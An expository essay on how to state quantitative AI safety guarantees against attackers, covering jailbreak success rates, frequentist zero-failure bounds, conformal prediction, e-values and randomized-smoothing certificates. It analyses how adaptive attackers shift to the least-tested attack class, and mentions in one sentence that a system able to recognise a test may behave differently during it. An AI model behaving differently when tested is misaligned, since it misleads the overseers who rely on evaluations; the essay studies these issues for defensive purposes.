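# Frequentist Bounds, Bayesian Credences and Imprecise Probabilities as Forms of AI Safety Guarantee

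## What a safety guarantee claims, and what is unknown about the attacker

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a stated upper limit on the chance that the system fails, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Engineers have long used such limits for reactors, aircraft and medical devices, but an AI system often fails because someone attacks it. An attack is an input, or a series of inputs, that someone designs to make the system do what its developers forbid, such as a "jailbreak", in which a user rewords a request until a chatbot complies. How often attacks succeed depends on both the system and the attacks people send, and developers usually know much less about the people than about the system. Statistics and decision theory offer three main ways to state a limit despite this ignorance: a frequentist confidence bound, a Bayesian degree of belief, and a bound that holds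 across a set of probability distributions.

Nobody can rely on the claim "this system fails against at most 1 attack in 1,000" without knowing which attacks it covers and how sure its author is.

### Which attacks

Researchers who test AI systems routinely report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. It points out that the probability has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model, which sets what counts as success, how often each harmful goal comes up, and what the attacker may do.

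Even the number of tries affects an attack's score. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique, one attack method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31 against the same model, but the higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the lower one came from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled fifty responses to each request at a setting that increases randomness, and for 83% of the requests at least one response was judged a success. An earlier study, with its own judge of success, had reported 31% for the same requests on a single try.

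A claim that attacks succeed 1 time in 1,000 can describe two systems that respond differently to repeated attacks. In one, every attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each independent try, so an attacker who tries 1,000 times gets through with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the other, one attack in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, so repeating the same attack doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

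Suppose, then, that somebody has settled what one attack is and what success means. Attacks still differ in kind, and a system may resist one kind much better than another. Sort them into attack classes, groups that the testers treat as alike, so that every attack falls into exactly one. The risk that an attack succeeds is then

R = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ = Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that an attack belongs to class i, and qᵢ is the chance that an attack of class i succeeds. The pᵢ add up to 1 and together make up the attack distribution. R is a weighted average of the qᵢ, with the attack distribution as the weights. Testers learn about the qᵢ by attacking the system themselves. They learn nothing about the pᵢ that way, because the pᵢ belong to the attackers.

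The formula and the figures in the running example both come from nuclear engineering. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study the computer systems that shut down a reactor when something goes wrong in the plant. Each incident makes a demand on the system, the demands fall into classes, and the engineers want to know how often the system fails to respond. The paper's numerical example has 3,000 simulated demands in five classes, with no failures. Below, the five classes represent classes of attack on an AI system, although nobody ran these 3,000 attacks. The numbers are useful as an example because they are small, clean and uneven.

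| Attack class | Test attacks | Successes | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 0 | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 0 | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Total | 3,000 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the test profile. For example, class 5 could be blunt harmful requests and class 3 an elaborate technique that the testers rarely encountered.

Suppose that one in five class 3 attacks succeeds (q₃ = 0.2) and that no attack of any other class does. Six tests would miss this weakness with probability 0.8⁶, about 26%, so the clean record in the table would not be very surprising. (A weakness of that size in class 5 would almost certainly have shown up in 1,500 tests.) With the system unchanged, R still depends on the mix of real attacks. If they come in the same proportions as the tests, R = 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, and the claim of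 1 in 1,000 is true. If class 3 makes up a tenth of real attacks, R is 1 in 50, and if it makes up all of them, R is 1 in 5.

Moving the example from reactors to AI changes two things. First, reactor engineers try to match the test profile to the frequency of each kind of incident, and nothing directs incidents towards the classes with the fewest tests, but attackers can direct their attacks there. Second, the zeros in the table are harder to verify. Each simulated incident should shut the reactor down, so a failure is easy to see, whereas a person or a program has to judge whether an AI system's response did what the attacker wanted. If the judge misses a fifth of the successful attacks and raises no false alarms, the recorded rate will on average be a fifth too low. The running example assumes a judge who makes no mistakes.

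### How sure

The other gap in the claim concerns confidence, where "uncertainty" can mean two things. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) separates "uncertainty-in-the-world" from uncertainty in our "beliefs-about-the-world". A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances return. The inputs and their timing vary, and a failure probability summarizes that variation. The probability is a fixed number, like the share of red balls in an urn. Engineers may be unsure of it, but more testing would reduce their doubt, as more draws from the urn would. Chance in the world is usually called aleatory uncertainty, and doubt about a fixed fact is called epistemic uncertainty. Many language models add a further layer of chance because they pick their words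 partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. The qᵢ average over that chance as well.

In the example, q₃ is a fixed property of the system. Six tests leave a lot of uncertainty about it, and six hundred would leave much less. If attacks arrive like draws from an urn whose contents stay the same, the class of the next attack is random, but the proportions of the classes in the urn, the pᵢ, are also fixed. Testing the system more does not reduce uncertainty about those proportions.

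The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s illustrates the problem with a claim that has no stated confidence. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. After a review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues note that it was unclear how confident the assessor was in the accepted figure, how confident the regulator needed to be, and what became of the remaining doubt. The software went through extensive statistical testing only after the licensing, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 at a high level of confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo put the number of simulated demands at 5,000.

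The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than the urn suggests. A coin toss is the standard case of chance, yet somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction has a clear meaning only inside a given model. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, likewise calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining. This matters for attackers because the next attack may look to the defender like a draw from an urn, even though the attacker chose it, perhaps after reading about the defence. Assigning any pᵢ to the attack models that choice as chance.

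### Four kinds of attacker

The harm the modelling does depends on how the pᵢ behave. It does the least harm when the attacker is fixed but unknown, meaning that the attack distribution is constant but the developer doesn't know it. In practice, this attacker may be a whole population of users with settled habits. A developer who can recognise attacks in the logs can count them over time, which reduces uncertainty about the pᵢ much as testing reduces uncertainty about the qᵢ.

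With a drifting attacker, the pᵢ change over time for reasons that may be unrelated to this defence, such as a technique spreading or a tool becoming cheaper. Old logs become a less reliable guide to the current pᵢ, and nobody knows how quickly.

An abrupt case of this occurred in autumn 2026, in attacks on ordinary company computer systems. Companies in Japan report data breaches through unauthorized access to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorized access") gives 166 reports for April 2026, 163 for May, 185 for June, 212 for July, 235 for August and 303 for September. In the first 16 days of October there were 830, a daily rate about five times September's. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the news site Nippon.com, compares the total since April, 2,094, with 1,256 for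 the whole previous fiscal year, and states that many of the breaches probably involved AI tools. An analyst who had extrapolated the trend from April to September would have expected a much smaller increase.

These are counts of reported breaches, so they depend on both the number of attacks and how often they succeed, and they can include one event twice if a company and its contractor both report it. British evidence helps separate the two factors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a 24 November post by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In the terms of the formula, the weaknesses stayed the same, but the attackers' side changed because software agents had made it fast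 and cheap to search for them. A limit per attack also doesn't account for the number of attacks. At 1 success in 1,000, ten times as many attacks bring ten times as many successes.

According to the NCSC, the agents also learn from their failures immediately. This makes them adaptive attackers, meaning that they choose attacks after learning something about the defence, so the pᵢ depend on the qᵢ. An attacker who knew every qᵢ and could use any class would always use the weakest one, and R would equal the largest qᵢ. In the hidden-weakness example above, that is 1 in 5, and the 2,994 tests on the other classes do not lower it. Real attackers seldom know this much and have to find the weak class by trial and error. In intermediate cases, people respond to a system without meaning to break it. Human drivers, for example, may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they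 are used to them, which would make the earlier safety record less useful as evidence.

An attacker may also use a class of attack that nobody tested and that none of the table's five rows covers. Sometimes the testers knew of the class but had no time to test it, and sometimes they had never thought of it. Fauriat argues that this second kind of ignorance differs from both chance and ordinary doubt, because an analyst can compute error bars only for what the analysis includes, and anything outside it "does not appear at all".

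That is a little too strong, because an analyst can add a row for "everything else", with share p₆ and an unknown success chance q₆. Since q₆ cannot exceed 1, the row adds at most p₆ to the risk. But to keep the total below 1 in 1,000, the analyst must assume that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 will come from outside the five tested classes, and no test of the system supports that. If the attacker is also adaptive, p₆ can be 1, and the bound becomes vacuous because it excludes no level of risk.

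### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

These are old problems in reliability engineering. They became prominent in AI safety with proposals to give AI systems quantitative guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do.

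Much of the case that Dalrymple and colleagues make against testing concerns the pᵢ. Test evidence carries over only if the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. When people try to break a system, they may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Even without attackers, the inputs will shift over long periods, partly because powerful AI creates new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume a shift. They also worry about the qᵢ, because a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, and then even the clean record in the table would be misleading.

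Their remedy has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. The world model has to include the attacker's behaviour, and it should handle both "Bayesian" uncertainty, where one can assign probabilities, and "Knightian" uncertainty, where one cannot. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. For human behaviour, they suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification for each one.

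The world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but an explicit assumption about attackers can be just as wrong as a tacit one. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to take several forms: a proof that the system always meets the specification, a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

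The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has since pursued the idea through *Safeguarded AI*, a programme to equip AI-written code, control systems and models with quantitative guarantees. According to its page, the programme narrowed its focus in May 2026 to tools and cybersecurity, where the main problem is defending against attackers. The mathematical expertise ARIA gathered includes imprecise probability, the study of what one can conclude from a set of distributions when the evidence does not single out one.

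A bound on a probability can still mean different things. Suppose the claim about 1 attack in 1,000 is based on the 3,000 tests. A frequentist reports that the limit comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the testing, would set the limit below the true risk at most 5% of the time. A Bayesian starts with beliefs held before the tests, updates them on the results, and reports being 95% sure that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. Someone who declines to settle on one distribution names a credal set, a closed and convex set of distributions that the evidence leaves open, and reports that the next attack succeeds with probability at most 1 in 1,000 under every distribution in the set.

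## Frequentist bounds from testing, and what happens when the attacks differ from the tests

A frequentist bound for the running example starts from the test result, which is that the testers launched 3,000 attacks and none succeeded. We assume for now that they drew their attacks at random from the mix that real attackers use, so that each had the same chance R of succeeding. If R were 0.01, the probability of all 3,000 failing would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 12 trillion. If R were 0.0001, it would have been 74%. The result therefore almost rules out an R of 0.01 but is little evidence against an R of 0.0001.

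To get a bound, the analyst picks a tolerance α, say 5%, and discards every value q that would have produced a clean record with a probability below α. With N tests, the largest value left solves

(1 − q)ᴺ = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/N)

For N = 3,000 and α = 0.05, q is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. When q is small, it is approximately ln(1/α)/N, which is about 3/N at 95% confidence and 4.6/N at 99%. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes ten times as many clean tests, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence needs about 30,000.

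This is the zero-failure case of a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The general method also covers tests with failures. The bound is the value of q at which the probability of as many failures as were observed, or fewer, is α. If one of the 3,000 attacks had succeeded, the bound would be 0.0016.

The 95% is the procedure's coverage. Suppose many teams each test a system and compute a bound this way. If a system's true risk is below 0.000998, its bound can't be too low, because successes in the tests only raise the bound. If a system is riskier than that, its bound is too low only when the tests were unusually lucky, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) explains that the probability statement is about the bounds one might have computed, and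 that the failure probability is a fixed unknown.

### What the standard requires

All of this relied on the tests being a random draw from the real attacks. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, recommends this kind of statistical testing and makes that its first condition. Bishop and Povyakalo list five:

1. The test cases have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
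2. The test runs are independent of one another as far as the causes of failure go.
3. The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. None of them fails.

The tests of the Sizewell B reactor's protection software probably come about as close to meeting these conditions as is possible in practice. Littlewood and Wright describe what is evidently the same test, drawing on discussions in which one of them took part. The utility offered to support the figure of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which requires 4,603 of the planned 5,000 demands to be run without a failure. Both sides accepted that the utility's simulator produced sensor readings that were statistically representative of real incidents. The protection system returns to its initial state after a shutdown, so one test cannot affect the next. A failure to shut down is also easy to see.

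The tests ran on only one of the system's four hardware divisions, while the complete system uses two-out-of-four voting. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*, show that this need not weaken the claim, because if all the divisions run the same software, they share the same defects, and it doesn't matter which one the engineers test.

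Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the distributions in the first condition must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The supplier's records of past use would normally leave this mode out, since nobody regards maintenance as operation. If the triggering input occasionally occurs in the new setting, the software occasionally fails, even though the two distributions differ at only one point. Ladkin and Littlewood add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the input could cause almost continual failure. Many attackers of AI systems are looking for this kind of input.

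Conditions that nobody thought to record can also differ between testing and use. The developer of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Specialists disagree about whether software fits the model. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that it is "flawed" to treat runs of a program as independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the model's constraints. If Ladkin is right, the mathematics holds, but anyone who claims a bound must still show that the system satisfies those constraints. A chatbot that begins every conversation afresh might satisfy the second condition above, but an AI agent that carries notes from one task to the next probably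 would not.

Nuclear engineers use only some kinds of test to bound a device's failure probability. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes the practice at EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. For a statistical test, engineers write down a probabilistic model of how the device will be used, draw test cases from it at random, and derive an upper bound with a confidence level. For what EDF calls enhanced functional testing, they investigate specific concerns, such as unusual scenarios or gaps in the supplier's documentation. This gives them confidence about those concerns but no failure probability. Red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, mostly resembles the second kind. Testers choose attacks they think might work, so their count of failed attempts can't simply be used as N in the formula.

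Even the statistical tests depend on someone's choice of model. For relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, EDF's profile gave each of four protective functions a weight of one quarter in every operating sequence. These equal weights look more like a convention than measured frequencies. A developer who has to guess at attackers' preferences has less information for choosing weights.

### When attackers use a different mix

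Bishop and Povyakalo's 2016 paper drops the first condition and works out the cost. It keeps the attack classes apart. If class i has success chance qᵢ, the probability of the clean record in the running example is

(1 − q₁)²³⁴ (1 − q₂)⁵⁴⁰ (1 − q₃)⁶ (1 − q₄)⁷²⁰ (1 − q₅)¹⁵⁰⁰

As before, the analyst discards every combination of qᵢ that makes this smaller than α. This leaves a set of combinations, whereas the simple calculation left a range of single values. For any attack distribution, the bound on R = Σ pᵢqᵢ is the highest R that any combination in the set produces.

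A computer can find that maximum, but an approximation shows what drives it. Because (1 − q)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−nq), every combination in the set satisfies

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

where nᵢ is the number of tests in class i. At 95% confidence the right-hand side is 3.0, and it works like a budget. Raising qᵢ uses up the budget at a rate of nᵢ and adds to the risk at a rate of pᵢ. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the highest pᵢ/nᵢ, and the risk is at most

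max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α) = max(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) × ln(1/α)/N

where p̂ᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of class i in the tests. The last factor, ln(1/α)/N, is the old bound. A change in the mix multiplies it by at most the largest ratio of actual share to tested share. If the mix matches the tests, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes.

If a tenth of all attacks shift from class 5, which had 1,500 tests, to class 3, which had 6, the share of class 3 rises from 0.002 to 0.102. That is a factor of 51, and it raises the approximate bound from 0.0010 to 0.051. The exact maximum is lower, because the approximation is loose when a class has few tests. Six clean tests cap q₃ at 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39, so the maximum is 0.102 × 0.39 = 0.040. In the earlier case of a hidden weakness, where one in five class 3 attacks succeeds, the true risk under this mix is 0.0204, which is about 20 times the old bound but below the new one.

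If an attacker uses only class 3, the bound is 0.39. For a class with no tests, the factor in the product is (1 − q)⁰, which equals 1 for every q. The test record therefore excludes no value of q, so the bound for an attacker who uses only that class is 1.

Extra tests partly fix this. The table gives the 95% bound for several mixes, first with the original 3,000 tests and then with 300 more in class 3, none of which found a failure.

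| Mix of real attacks | Original tests | 300 more in class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original tests | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| A tenth moves from class 5 to class 3 | 0.040 | 0.0010 |
| A tenth moves from class 5 to class 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| Class 3 only | 0.39 | 0.0097 |
| Class 1 only | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| An untested class only | 1 | 1 |

With 10% more testing, the shift into class 3 becomes harmless. The worst shift of a tenth is then into class 1, which gives a bound of about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0022, but their formula gives 0.0023, which also fits their stated factor of 2.3.) Adding 300 tests to every class increases the original total by half and keeps the bound at 0.0010 for any shift of up to a tenth.

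The formula also shows that small errors about attackers matter most for classes that are rarely tested. If testers give a class one millionth of their tests, and its real share might be one ten-thousandth higher, the bound can grow a hundredfold, even though the class is still rare. An older formula by Ehrenberger, which adds up contributions from all the classes, does not capture this effect, and in the example with a tenth moved to class 3 it gives less than a sixth of the correct bound.

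The set of surviving qᵢ depends only on the tests, not on the attack distribution. So if the true qᵢ lie in the set, the bounds for all possible mixes are correct at once, including the mix that an adaptive attacker picks after studying the defence. The defender therefore does not need to estimate the pᵢ and can quote the bound for the least tested class, 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of tests in that class. With the 3,000 tests spread evenly, 600 to a class, that bound is 0.0050 against every mix of the five classes. To lower it to 0.0010, the testers need about 3,000 clean tests in each class, or 15,000 in all. If they have reason to believe that no class will make up more than half of the attacks, 1,500 in each are enough.

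This guarantee holds against attackers who choose among classes. But attackers also choose within a class, and there the guarantee still depends on the first condition. The 600 tests in a class are drawn from the testers' way of producing such attacks. An attacker who finds one wording in the class that always works, like the input that triggers maintenance mode, can send only that wording and succeed every time. Splitting the classes more finely helps only as far as the testers can foresee the splits, and each new class needs its own full set of tests.

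### Whether the confidence applies to this system

Coverage describes the procedure that produces an interval, but a regulator has to decide about one particular system. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, accepted that once the analyst has computed an interval, it either contains the true value or it doesn't, and no probability between 0 and 1 applies. People find this hard to accept. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the requirement holds, which a Bayesian analysis can justify but a frequentist one cannot.

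A frequentist guarantee can hold across a series of different tests as well as across repetitions of the same one. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, describes a long series of unrelated problems, from astronomy to highway traffic, in each of which a researcher tests a different hypothesis at a chosen error rate. Over the whole series, the share of true hypotheses that the researchers wrongly reject will be close to the average of the rates they chose. Neyman invites doubters to make up a few hundred such problems and check by computer. Critics often object that the guarantee only means something if somebody repeats the same test on the same system many times, which nobody does, but Neyman calls this a misunderstanding. A regulator who approves many different systems can therefore rely on the procedure without testing any of them twice.

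Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, goes further and assigns a number to a particular interval. Suppose you forecast whether the interval contains the true value, and your loss is the squared difference between your forecast and the outcome (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). For a procedure with exactly 95% coverage, the average loss is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95 and 0.05 for a forecast of 1. No other constant forecast does better than 0.95, either before or after the data come in. If a visible feature of the data is associated with higher or lower coverage, the forecaster should adjust. For example, the forecast should be 1 for an interval that runs from minus infinity to infinity.

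That last provision is a problem for the zero-failure bound. Suppose a company puts 1,000 systems through the 3,000-attack test, and all of them have a true risk slightly above 0.0010. About 50 pass, as the procedure allows, and the bound is false for all 50. Neyman's long run includes the 950 that failed, but a regulator who sees only the systems that passed sees only false bounds. The clean record is a visible feature that changes the coverage by an amount that depends on the unknown risks. Lee's theorem on adjusting the forecast requires a feature whose effect is the same whatever the true value is, so it can't be used to calculate a new number here. To say what share of the passing systems are safe, one needs a prior, known or assumed, for how many were safe to begin with.

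Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat a 99% bound of 1 in 1,000 as if it were the true failure probability, because in the remaining 1% the failure probability could be anything up to 1. Bishop and colleagues point out that the 99% also holds only if the test conditions are as assumed. Doubt about those conditions lowers the confidence, usually by an amount that only expert judgement can determine. For AI systems under attack, I expect that doubt to matter more than the choice between 95% and 99%.

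### Averages that hide a weak group

Coverage is an average over cases, so an attacker can look for the cases where it is lowest. Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach guarantees to machine-learning models, illustrates how far statistics can prevent this. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model and assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution.

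Suppose a developer has a filter that sorts prompts into kinds of attack, with "harmless" as one of the labels. The developer sets aside, say, 999 prompts that were not used in training and whose correct labels are known, and scores each one by how badly its correct label fits the filter's output. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new prompt, the filter reports every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 950, and so that the reported set includes the correct label, is therefore at least 95%.

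The guarantee holds only on average across prompts. If 4% of prompts use some unusual technique, the filter can be wrong about every one of them and still reach 95%, provided it is right about 99% of the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes the same problem for groups of patients, who would get inaccurate predictions without knowing it. The problem is worse for a filter because attackers, unlike patients, can deliberately join the group it handles badly.

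Conditional coverage would be a better guarantee, since it means 95% coverage for every kind of case, whatever the distribution. But Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that when the method predicts a number and the features of a case vary continuously, any method with that guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length. The reason is similar to the one for the untested attack class. With continuous features, the data almost never contain the exact case being predicted, and some distribution behaves normally everywhere except in a tiny region around that case. The data would probably look the same with or without that exception, so a method that has to be right under both distributions can't exclude any value. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that the difficulty remains even for weaker versions of conditional coverage.

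Statisticians get around the result in two ways. One is to assume that similar cases behave similarly, so that coverage in each small neighbourhood approaches the target as the data grow. That is reasonable for patients, but many attacks work because a small change to the input produces a large change in the response. The other is to settle for a short list of groups and set a separate threshold for each. At 95% coverage, each group then needs at least 19 examples with known labels. Class 3 has only 6, so its threshold would have to be the seventh value in a ranking of six, and the filter has to report every label. Both ways still assume that new cases resemble old ones within a group. Two other methods try to avoid that assumption: adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the threshold during use, and certificates cover every attack in a defined set.

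### Testing until the result looks good

The bound also assumes that the testers didn't keep testing until they got the result they wanted. Kuball describes how EDF tested a device it wanted to use, which detects when the strain on a component changes too quickly. In a series of more than 3,000 tests, the device sometimes failed to raise the alarm when the change was only slightly too fast. The engineers traced this to an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting to the nearest five seconds. They reconfigured the device and ran a fresh set of tests, which it passed.

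Starting again from zero after a failure discards the earlier successes, but Littlewood and Wright show that it can still be too lenient, because it ignores the failure too. A system that takes the test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. One with a risk just above 0.0010 passes the 3,000-attack test about 5% of the time, but has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. EDF's engineers had found and removed a specific cause, which is much better evidence than a lucky rerun, but the formula gives the same bound in both cases. Littlewood and Wright's own Bayesian rules make the next test longer after an early failure. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the system must then complete 5,635 demands without failing, instead of 4,602.

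Frequentists can address this with e-values, which allow a tester to look at the results at any time and stop at will. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is easiest to understand as the result of a series of bets. A tester starts with £1 and bets, test by test and at fair odds, against the hypothesis that attacks succeed at least 1 time in 1,000. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and by a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches £20, the tester can stop and reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence.

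The boldest bet stakes everything on each attack failing. Every clean test multiplies the money by 1/0.999, and a single successful attack loses all of it. The money passes £20 after 2,995 clean tests, the same number the zero-failure formula requires for a bound of 0.001. A more cautious bettor could accept a smaller gain of 0.08% per clean test in return for keeping a fifth of the money when an attack succeeds. Reaching £20 then takes 3,743 tests if no attack succeeds, 25% more than with the boldest bet, and about 5,750 if one does.

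When developers patch the system after a successful attack, they can't carry over its e-value, because the winnings so far came from bets on the old version. A simple remedy is to test each version separately, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time. These chances add up to no more than 5%, so the chance of ever passing a version with a risk above 0.001 is at most 5%, however many versions the developers try. To pass, the first version needs 3,688 clean tests, the second 4,380, and the tenth nearly 10,000.

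## Guarantees that need no attack distribution

The bounds from testing hold only if the tests resemble the real attacks, at least within each class. A defender can avoid this requirement by supplying the randomness, for example by adding noise with an exactly known distribution to every input. The confidence level can then refer to the noise, and the claim can cover every attack in a defined set, or every possible sequence of attacks.

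### Adding noise to images

An attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the pixels so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers trained classifiers to resist known attacks, but stronger attacks then broke many of these defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wanted a guarantee that no later attack could overturn. Their paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses randomized smoothing, a method that earlier papers had proposed with looser guarantees.

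The method turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier's answer is the category that the original classifier would most often give if someone added random Gaussian noise to every pixel. Suppose the original answers "cat" on at least a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can make the smoothed classifier answer anything else. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

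The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The classifier that then loses the most "cat" answers has a flat boundary between "cat" and everything else, at right angles to δ. Its share of "cat" answers falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which is still above one half as long as |δ| is less than r. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

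For a neural network, the procedure has to estimate p. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning category, then on 100,000 fresh ones to count how often that category comes up. From the count it computes a 99.9% lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above one half, it returns the category and a radius, and otherwise it abstains. With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 "cat" answers, for example, the lower bound on p is 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so the radius is 0.63. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by 161 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, and the answer would still be "cat".

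The 0.1% chance of error comes entirely from the 100,000 draws of noise. It doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how they choose an attack, because the certificate covers every change within the radius. Testers who sample attacks from a class may miss the one version that always works, but if the certificate is correct, no such version exists within the radius.

Large radii are expensive. If all 100,000 copies agree, the zero-failure bound puts p at 0.99993 or more and the radius at 3.8σ. A million unanimous copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

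| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures are from 2019, and other researchers have extended the method since. The percentages come from 500 test images, so they apply only to similar images. An attacker who also chooses the original image can pick one that has no certificate.

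Certifying one image took 110 seconds, which is too slow for everyday use. With 100 noisy copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer when the vote was close, which happened for 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can exploit this with a change inside the radius that brings the vote near a tie. The system then gives no answer, but it is still very unlikely to give a wrong one.

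In the formula R = Σ pᵢqᵢ, a certificate proves that q is zero for one class of attacks, small changes to certified images. The sum still includes a term for all other attacks, and an adaptive attacker can switch to those.

### One attack program, every setting

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a classifier for a whole population of images instead of one image at a time. The risk is the share of images that the classifier gets right before an attack and wrong after it. A classifier is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that any classifier with a risk above α would pass with probability at most ζ. The experiments use α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05.

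Attack programs have settings, such as the number of steps they take, and an attacker will use whichever settings work best. The risk therefore has to be below α for every setting on a finite list. For each setting, the testers run the attack on 1,000 images and calculate a p-value, which is small when the attack succeeds too rarely to fit a risk above α. The classifier passes only if the largest p-value is at most 0.05. By the published formula, the attack may succeed on at most 80 of the 1,000 images under each setting.

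Feng and colleagues don't need the correction for luck that running many tests at once usually requires. An unsafe classifier has a risk above α in at least one setting, and it can pass only by being lucky in that setting, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about which setting the attacker chooses, just as the bound for the least tested class needed no assumption about the mix of attacks.

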